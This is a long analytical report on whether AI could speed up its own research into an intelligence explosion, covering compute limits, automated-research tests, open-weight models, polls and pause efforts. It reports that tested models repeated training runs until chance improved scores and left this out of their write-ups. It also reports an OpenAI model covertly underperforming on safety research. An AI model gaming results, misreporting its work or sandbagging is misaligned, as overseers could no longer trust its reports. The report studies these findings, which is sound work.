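A developer with a fixed stock of chips can run a limited number of AI researchers on them. If those researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. The second then takes nine months, because twice as many researchers are working on it, and the third takes less than seven. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into four years, so a physical limit would have to end the process. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

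The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each gain now leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, the loop adds only 11 to 25 percent to the progress from people and new chips. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. His estimate describes the AI of 2026, and the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

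### Would a shortage of compute choke it?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, so waiting for experiments is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. If waiting takes half of a project's time, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company uses AI in its research, calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

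Better researchers might get around this by wasting fewer experiments and testing ideas on small models first. Testing on small models helps only if the results carry over to large ones. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a case in which they did not. Anthropic tested how well a weak model can train a stronger one. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the student's full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they had worked with models of at most 4 billion parameters, and when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no significant improvement. This is a single failure, and Anthropic evaluated the transfer in only one simple way. If such failures are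 common, though, automated researchers will need to run large experiments and will have to wait for chips.

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. In an earlier 2025 study, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI developers to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. The result depended on which measure of compute they assumed was important. Labour replaced compute well if the measure was total compute, but hardly at all if it was the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. A developer could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they achieve.

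OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel, asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If those two losses would be equally bad, losing a tenth of the compute would be worse than losing a tenth of the staff. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these fit the view that compute already limits research more than labour does. A shortage of chips would slow the loop but not stop it permanently, as long as factories keep making more of them.

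### Outside tests of automated research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. The human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, was too recent to be in either model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

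Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Sol's write-up left out the repeats. Someone would have to check all such work by hand, which uses up part of the time that automation saves. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still not as well as that method. They therefore have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as having them.

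The test covers one method and is hard to pass. Most human projects never produce anything as good as a method that outsiders would choose as a standard for comparison, so an AI could fail this test and still be as useful as an ordinary researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different standard. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

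The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, and dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget for thinking would not have helped.

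The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a tiny sample. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research, which needs this kind of judgement, and how much on improving a known score, which agents already do well. If thousands of small, measurable improvements are enough to reach superintelligence, poor judgement will delay it much less.

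### What the developers report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows:

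| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October update also gives success rates by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. These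 are a few people's recollections, but they concern the part of research at which agents did worst in the outside tests.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at frontier developers and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. Amodei goes further, claiming that AI has drastically sped up progress. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses Gemini models to propose programs and keeps those that score best in automatic tests. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, a small case of an AI system speeding up the training of the models it is built on.

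None of these accounts describes AI doing all of AI research without people. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Its September account also shows that restricting one model can shift chips to others. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent, but increases for its other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A rule that covers only the most capable model may therefore move most of the chips it frees to other work, which could include research for the next one.

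### Why tests and company accounts differ

The outside tests required AI to complete a whole project, while OpenAI counts tasks within projects that people direct. An agent can do well on OpenAI's measure and badly on the outside tests. If a project consists of ten successive tasks and an agent succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, it finishes the project without help only 35 percent of the time. People can rescue the other attempts by correcting one step. In the six months before September, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one such intervention.

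Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the increase. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes.

Investors like to hear that research is speeding up, and AI companies also give this acceleration as the reason they need to be careful. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown at the same time as the company published its figures. Appealing to investors and arguing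 for caution are both motives to show a lot of acceleration, so outside checks are valuable.

However, outside checks are usually out of date. By December 2026, developers had replaced every model that failed Owen and Bye's test without knowing the answer, as well as the main model Kirgis and colleagues used. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met its standard for an employee. This is some evidence that the weaknesses have persisted, although Epoch AI's work differs from training models.

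AI's abilities are also uneven, or "jagged" (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*), so a good result in one kind of work is weak evidence of ability in another. Epoch AI has therefore divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each. OpenAI has begun to sort its agents' work by the same scheme, and finds that high-level planning is a minimal share of that work. If other developers did this too, outsiders could see which tasks still need people and how quickly the number of such tasks is falling.

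### Openness and the number of developers

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing results probably speeds up AI research in the short run, because others can build on them. He thought that in the long run it would make the race closer and make it less likely that one group ends up with all the power. In a closer race, a leader whose rivals know nearly everything it knows would risk losing its lead if it stopped for safety work just before the end. Bostrom was more favourable to sharing safety techniques, since a rival who copies them becomes less dangerous.

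The leading developers now publish much less about how they train their models, but others still catch up quickly. The easiest followers to measure are those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at almost ten months in December 2024. Both articles use scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

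In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Three months is probably too low for general ability as well. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

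Even if open-weight models lag the frontier by ten months, they greatly increase the number of people who would have to hold back. Borretti counted two companies at the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai, MiniMax and Amazon have all released open-weight models within roughly half a year of it, bringing the total to at least seven. If each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping to a pause for a year, the probability that all of them do so is 90 percent for two developers and 70 percent for seven. It falls to 8 percent if fifty groups can build on the released models.

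The last step matters most, because nobody can recall a model once people have copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about safeguards, which no developer can enforce after a download. The same applies to a pause. If an open-weight model could do AI research as well as OpenAI hopes its own will by 2028, anyone with enough chips could run a team of automated AI researchers a few months later. Training a better model would still take a great deal of compute, which would exclude most of them at first.

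Followers may also need longer than the measured lag to pass a leader that stopped. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Followers learn from leaders which goals are achievable, and some train their models on the answers of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Without anyone to copy, they might need years to make progress that now takes months. A pause by the leaders would therefore gain more than three months, but nobody has observed a pause long enough to say how much more.

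A strong research loop, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, would tend to reduce the number of developers in contention. If automated research let the leader make five months of progress every month while followers kept their old pace, a three-month lead would grow to 51 months within a year, and very few developers would still matter. Many will remain in contention if the loop stays weak or followers soon automate their own research.

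### Secrecy, staff and theft

Secrecy can lengthen a developer's lead, but it works poorly when people move between employers. A researcher who leaves still knows which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a rival months of computing. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so a rival can do it without inside help.

Spies can obtain information about AI development that staff and published models don't reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reports that OpenAI caught an engineer on its staff planting a bug in October 2026, and asks how many more spies there are. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had obtained its models' parameters. Anyone who stole the parameters could release the model to everyone. Guarding models better is therefore one of the few practices that both cautious developers and those racing ahead would want.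 But secrecy also keeps governments and rivals from seeing whether a developer has stopped development.

### Would AI decline to build its successor?

Chalmers suggested that AI systems might choose not to create more intelligent ones. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This is only weak evidence for Chalmers's suggestion, because the model held back on safety work and did better on the same kind of task when the purpose was to make AI more capable. OpenAI also did not find the exact cause. Even a model that did object to building successors would be an obstacle only if its developer failed to notice the objection, or could neither train it away nor use a different model.

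### Seeing past the released models

Outsiders can't test the strongest models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a graph in which OpenAI disclosed how well its models predict text, a rough measure of what they learned in pretraining. The graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model, which OpenAI has not released. Outsiders know about that gap only because OpenAI chose to publish the graph, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged would show competitors where the company stands.

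Tests of released models therefore show only the minimum that AI can do. When a public model fails at research, a better one may already be succeeding inside the company. Even official evaluations can depend on what developers choose to share. METR relied partly on test scores provided by OpenAI when it judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

Faster progress eventually shows in released models, but METR notes that it shows only after a model already has the new capabilities, and the delay matters more as research speeds up. If a developer uses its models internally for six months before release, and its research has become three times as fast, the public is behind by eighteen months of progress at the old pace. Evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten that delay. For people outside, the first clear sign that recursive self-improvement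 had taken off might be the release of a model that it had already produced.

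## Surveys, public statements and lobbying records

Employees of the frontier developers would probably be the first to see AI research speeding up out of control, and many of them want a way to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed that July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Business Standard.

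The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown don't exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories' personal comments show that they agree on little else, so the 1,386 signatures aren't evidence that everyone who signed wants superintelligence delayed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind also expects an intelligence explosion but wants to capture its benefits. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more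 harm than good. He signed anyway because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In a trust game, where each developer will hold back only if it expects the others to, such common knowledge has some value even if no government responds. But a developer that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until someone arranges for the others to slow down.

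### Why people build what they fear

Sekhon's comment includes two motives for building very powerful AI, "curing diseases" and "understanding the cosmos". The second resembles the curiosity that Rotblat remembered as his colleagues' most common reason for staying at Los Alamos. Companies and their owners could also make a great deal of money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites reports that Sutskever's company was worth $30 billion the year after he left OpenAI, and that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

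People seldom admit to wanting status, so others have to infer it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. His evidence is the heroic tone of one paragraph at the end of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Amodei could have written that way for other reasons.

Unlike these motives, the belief that a careful builder is better than a careless one explains why someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would help to build it. Such a person reasons that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, that their own company would handle it more safely than its rivals, and that helping their company win therefore makes the world safer. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a political version of this argument in 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*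 quotes him as saying that people in liberal democracies should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than authoritarian governments.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to join an AI company. She puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if that company builds superintelligence first and 20 percent if a rival does. Without her, the company has a 30 percent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 17 percent. If she joins and raises that chance to 40 percent, the risk falls to 16 percent. She would expect joining to reduce the risk by more if she thought rivals were more dangerous.

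Her calculation leaves out how her joining affects the race. If a stronger competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, joining raises the overall risk to 18 percent. She also assumes that somebody is certain to build superintelligence. If there were a one-in-five chance that nobody would build it without her company's pressure on the others, staying out would cut the risk to 13.6 percent. Employees of every company can reason the same way, so five companies that each enter the race to protect the world from the other four would together create the race they fear.

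Someone who builds superintelligence only because others will should be willing to stop if the others stop, unlike someone who builds it out of curiosity or for money. *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence that such conditional willingness is common among people working on frontier AI, though people with the other motives could sign it too.

### What AI researchers think about risk and speed

AI researchers in general are less unanimous about the danger than the statement might suggest. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. In an earlier survey, the average for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. That category is broader, so the two results don't show that researchers have become less worried.

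Many researchers have also doubted that current methods will lead to anything so dangerous. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone with this view can work on larger models without believing that the work is helping to build superintelligence. The survey is now old, and some respondents may have changed their minds since AI began proving famous conjectures.

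There is less evidence on how fast people in the field want AI to be developed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, found that 52 percent of those who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group it lists. Even more of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. These workers can only have been a small part of the sample, and many probably apply AI rather than train frontier models. The poll is still some evidence that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* don't speak for everyone who works in AI.

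### A self-interested case for building

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could rationally accept a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

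His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. More generally, the risk has to be below

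1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Waiting can still be better, because safety research may reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and another year of research would cut it to 18 percent. The chance of surviving the launch rises from 80 to 82 percent, but 1 person in 40 dies during the year, so the two effects almost cancel out. Waiting would be worth it if the research cut the risk to 15 percent, but not if it cut the risk only to 19 percent. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly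 and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation. Pauses can go wrong, for example by pushing work into secret military programmes or by letting chips and algorithms improve until a dangerous model is cheap to build. He also counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves those of future generations to later work.

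Häggström objects most strongly to that restriction. He thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion by presenting it as what one moral perspective implies. He adds that most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and would find it absurd to be asked whether they'd accept a 20 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

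Bryson Gillette's poll of Americans supports Häggström's guess about what people want. In it, 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 66 percent called possible extinction a good reason not to, and only 16 percent were willing to let development go ahead under present conditions. Bostrom could answer that people who are unwilling misjudge their own interests, but they still would not have consented.

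Bostrom's argument matters here mainly because a few people could act on it without asking anyone. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish actors should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A safety technique that lowers the risk from unacceptable to merely high might therefore persuade such a person to launch. Jack Clark of Anthropic summarised Bostrom's case in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), so people at the frontier know of it, but that isn't evidence that anyone there is building superintelligence to live longer.

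### What governments aim for

The Chinese and US governments both say they want to lead in AI. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Both governments cite economic growth and national security as reasons.

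Neither aim requires superintelligence, because a country can lead whether AI advances slowly or quickly. But each government measures its lead against the other, so neither can slow down alone without giving up its aim. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown on these grounds. A joint slowdown would keep the countries in the same order, so the leader should find it easier to accept than the follower. This makes it awkward for the United States to cite China as its reason to continue, and for China to be asked to stop while it is behind.

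Economic growth gives governments a separate reason to continue developing AI, one that would remain even if they trusted each other completely. It is a weaker reason to build superintelligence in particular, since less capable AI could also raise productivity.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to share safety test results, and the international declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the next month. Such evidence is fragile, since Trump later revoked the order. The AI Now Institute instead calls the US government, under both presidents, the industry's "chief enabler". Both accounts can be true, because a government can fear a technology while subsidising it, much as a developer can fear what it builds.

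### What the public says

The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 percent of Americans who reject building superhuman AI now, which campaigners for a ban often cite, combines two groups. Bryson Gillette asked people about "superhuman AI", meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to this report's definition of superintelligence. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, another 34 percent would allow it once people had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

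Before answering, respondents read a description that included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and a warning that human-level AI might lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The description is fairly balanced, but few people think about AI in such terms when they vote. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.

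Other polls have found similar unease with simpler questions, most of them about AI in general. They include Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Politico's poll appears in a story that Currier reposted on an ethics blog. The Los Angeles Times reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives its dates.

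| Poll | Dates | Americans asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe |
| Fox News | 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Care, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% care, 20% speed |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 2% too slow |
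| Politico, in Currier | April 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI | 44% too quick |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | What to do about AI | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 Sept 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The matching 64 percent figures are a coincidence. Most respondents to the CBS poll seem to think AI is moving too fast, but they don't seem to want to ban anything.

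The Politico and YouGov polls were about a month apart, so most of the 27-point gap between them probably comes from the wording or the choice of respondents rather than a change in opinion. Wording mattered in an older poll too. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research with neutral wording, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. Support outweighed opposition in every version, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than the margin.

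It is also uncertain whether people fear extinction more than they used to. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a figure of 37 percent from another YouGov poll two years later. More recent polls show plenty of worry, but their questions are mostly about AI in general.

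Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI's present abilities. Among those who scored high, 79 percent thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who scored low. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured who had heard the warnings, and the gap may not show that knowledge makes people cautious. People who described themselves as experts were unusually open to unrestricted development.

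Most respondents to the CBS poll wanted to slow AI development but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They can have both only if China slows down too. When Fox News made voters choose between care and speed, four out of five chose care. The public therefore seems to want roughly what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want, but these polls don't show how many Americans would still support a slowdown if China refused to join it.

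### Agreement and importance

A politician can safely ignore a large majority if few of its members base their vote on the issue. In November 2026, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. CBS News exit polls (2026) also put the economy first and democracy second, though immigration was second among people who voted Republican.

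Suppose 70 percent of a district's voters want AI slowed down, but only 1 percent would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes a slowdown loses at most that 1 percent, and may win more votes through industry-funded advertising.

Voters who do care about AI don't know whom to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on it. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI. Fox News found voters split over who should regulate AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress.

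This could change quickly if AI affected something voters already care about. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and data centres were prominent in major races in 2026. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills, or for a candidate who promises to protect jobs, may slow AI down without having an opinion about superintelligence.

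### Lobbying and campaign money

Groups tied to the AI and cryptocurrency industries put millions of dollars into competitive elections in 2026, backing politicians they expected to support their agendas, according to the Politico story that Currier reposted. A strategist quoted in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), another repost of the story, urged the industry to invest "very aggressively" in persuading the public and policymakers that not being first in the AI race is dangerous. This suggests that the race is partly a message the industry has to sell because voters aren't already convinced by it.

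Supporters of restraint also pay for influence. The Future of Life Institute, for example, released its polling alongside the 2025 call for a ban. But the institute has no product to sell, and the companies have much larger budgets. A $100 million campaign would cost about 1/8,000 of what the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Lobbying is therefore a good sign of which rules a company wants but a poor measure of how much it wants them, because even a weak preference would justify spending so little.

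Lobbying has also contradicted public statements. Vox reported in 2023 that OpenAI was calling for regulation while it lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that OpenAI's calls for regulation were always limited to AGI or to models above some threshold, and so left out everything the company was already selling.

*Pacing the Frontier* similarly calls for tools to use later, without calling for restrictions on today's models. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so rules for automated research would soon affect work that is very important to the company. The support of the companies that endorsed the statement will be much more convincing if they lobby for such rules once legislators have drafted them.

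### Does talk of inevitability make it true?

The AI Now Institute argues that believing AGI will arrive helps bring it about, or at least brings about spending on it. Companies tell investors that AGI is close, and the investors pay for more computing power. If AGI seems inevitable, governments also have an excuse to do nothing, since another company would build it anyway. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have the same effect, because they make AI look all-powerful and give the United States a reason to keep it from China.

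An obvious objection is that models have become more capable regardless of what anyone said about them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct whether or not Anthropic's investors believed in AGI. The institute's own history supports this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, hoping for new weapons and fearing Japanese dominance, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative. Confident talk had raised the money, but the programme failed to produce the technology.

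But this shows only that belief can't make a bad method work. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, which investors wouldn't have provided without expecting AI to improve. So expectations probably affected when today's capabilities arrived.

Expectations could do more to discourage restraint. In one case of Roussel's model, two equal states each pause only if they are at least about 79 percent sure that the other will. If constant talk of an unstoppable race lowers their confidence from 85 to 70 percent, both will race and the prediction will come true. A widely believed promise to pause could likewise lead both to pause.

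Many people expect superhuman AI to be built but still oppose building it. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67 percent expected someone to develop it and 64 percent opposed developing it now or ever, so at least 31 percent expected something they opposed. But people who feel powerless may not act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to AI, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control it and that "it's going to evolve."

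### When words cost something

People may hide their motives or fail to understand them. A chief executive who talks about curing cancer may also want to be rich, and may not know which they would choose if the two conflicted. Statements about danger are just as hard to interpret, since people may make them out of real fear, to attract cautious researchers or to make a product sound powerful.

Sacrifices are better evidence of people's intentions than statements are. Pointer reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. That probably cost the company revenue, so the concern was more than talk. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and cancelling a release doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research. The episode shows that OpenAI will accept a short delay to one product, but it is very weak evidence that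 the company would give up superintelligence.

Motives also change with circumstances. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined to build the bomb before Germany did, and nearly all of them stayed after learning that Germany wasn't building one. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may sincerely believe that they would slow down if their rivals did, but they can't know until someone offers them an agreement that their rivals have already signed.

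## Attempts to slow or stop AI development, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet offered a frontier developer such an agreement. But since 2023, campaigners have asked developers to stop, the head of one company has asked the others to slow down with it, and governments have collected promises. Two companies have also held back some of their own work. These cases are better evidence of willingness than survey answers, but only where a developer gave something up by holding back.

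### The pause letter and the call for a ban

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year. No leading developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so the company may have gone six months without the kind of training run the letter described, but it did not commit to doing so or allow anyone to verify it.

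Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. He asks what anyone would have done with the time, since the models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His argument is fair for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, but less convincing for institutions. Governments could have spent the time designing inspections and waivers from competition law. That work didn't require a capable model to study, and developers' employees were still asking for both measures in 2026.

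Later in 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more detailed scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme ties a pause to a test result instead of a date, so nobody has to stop until there is evidence of danger. Developers have since adopted the testing but not the joint pause.

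In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so it could decide how strict its commitment would be.

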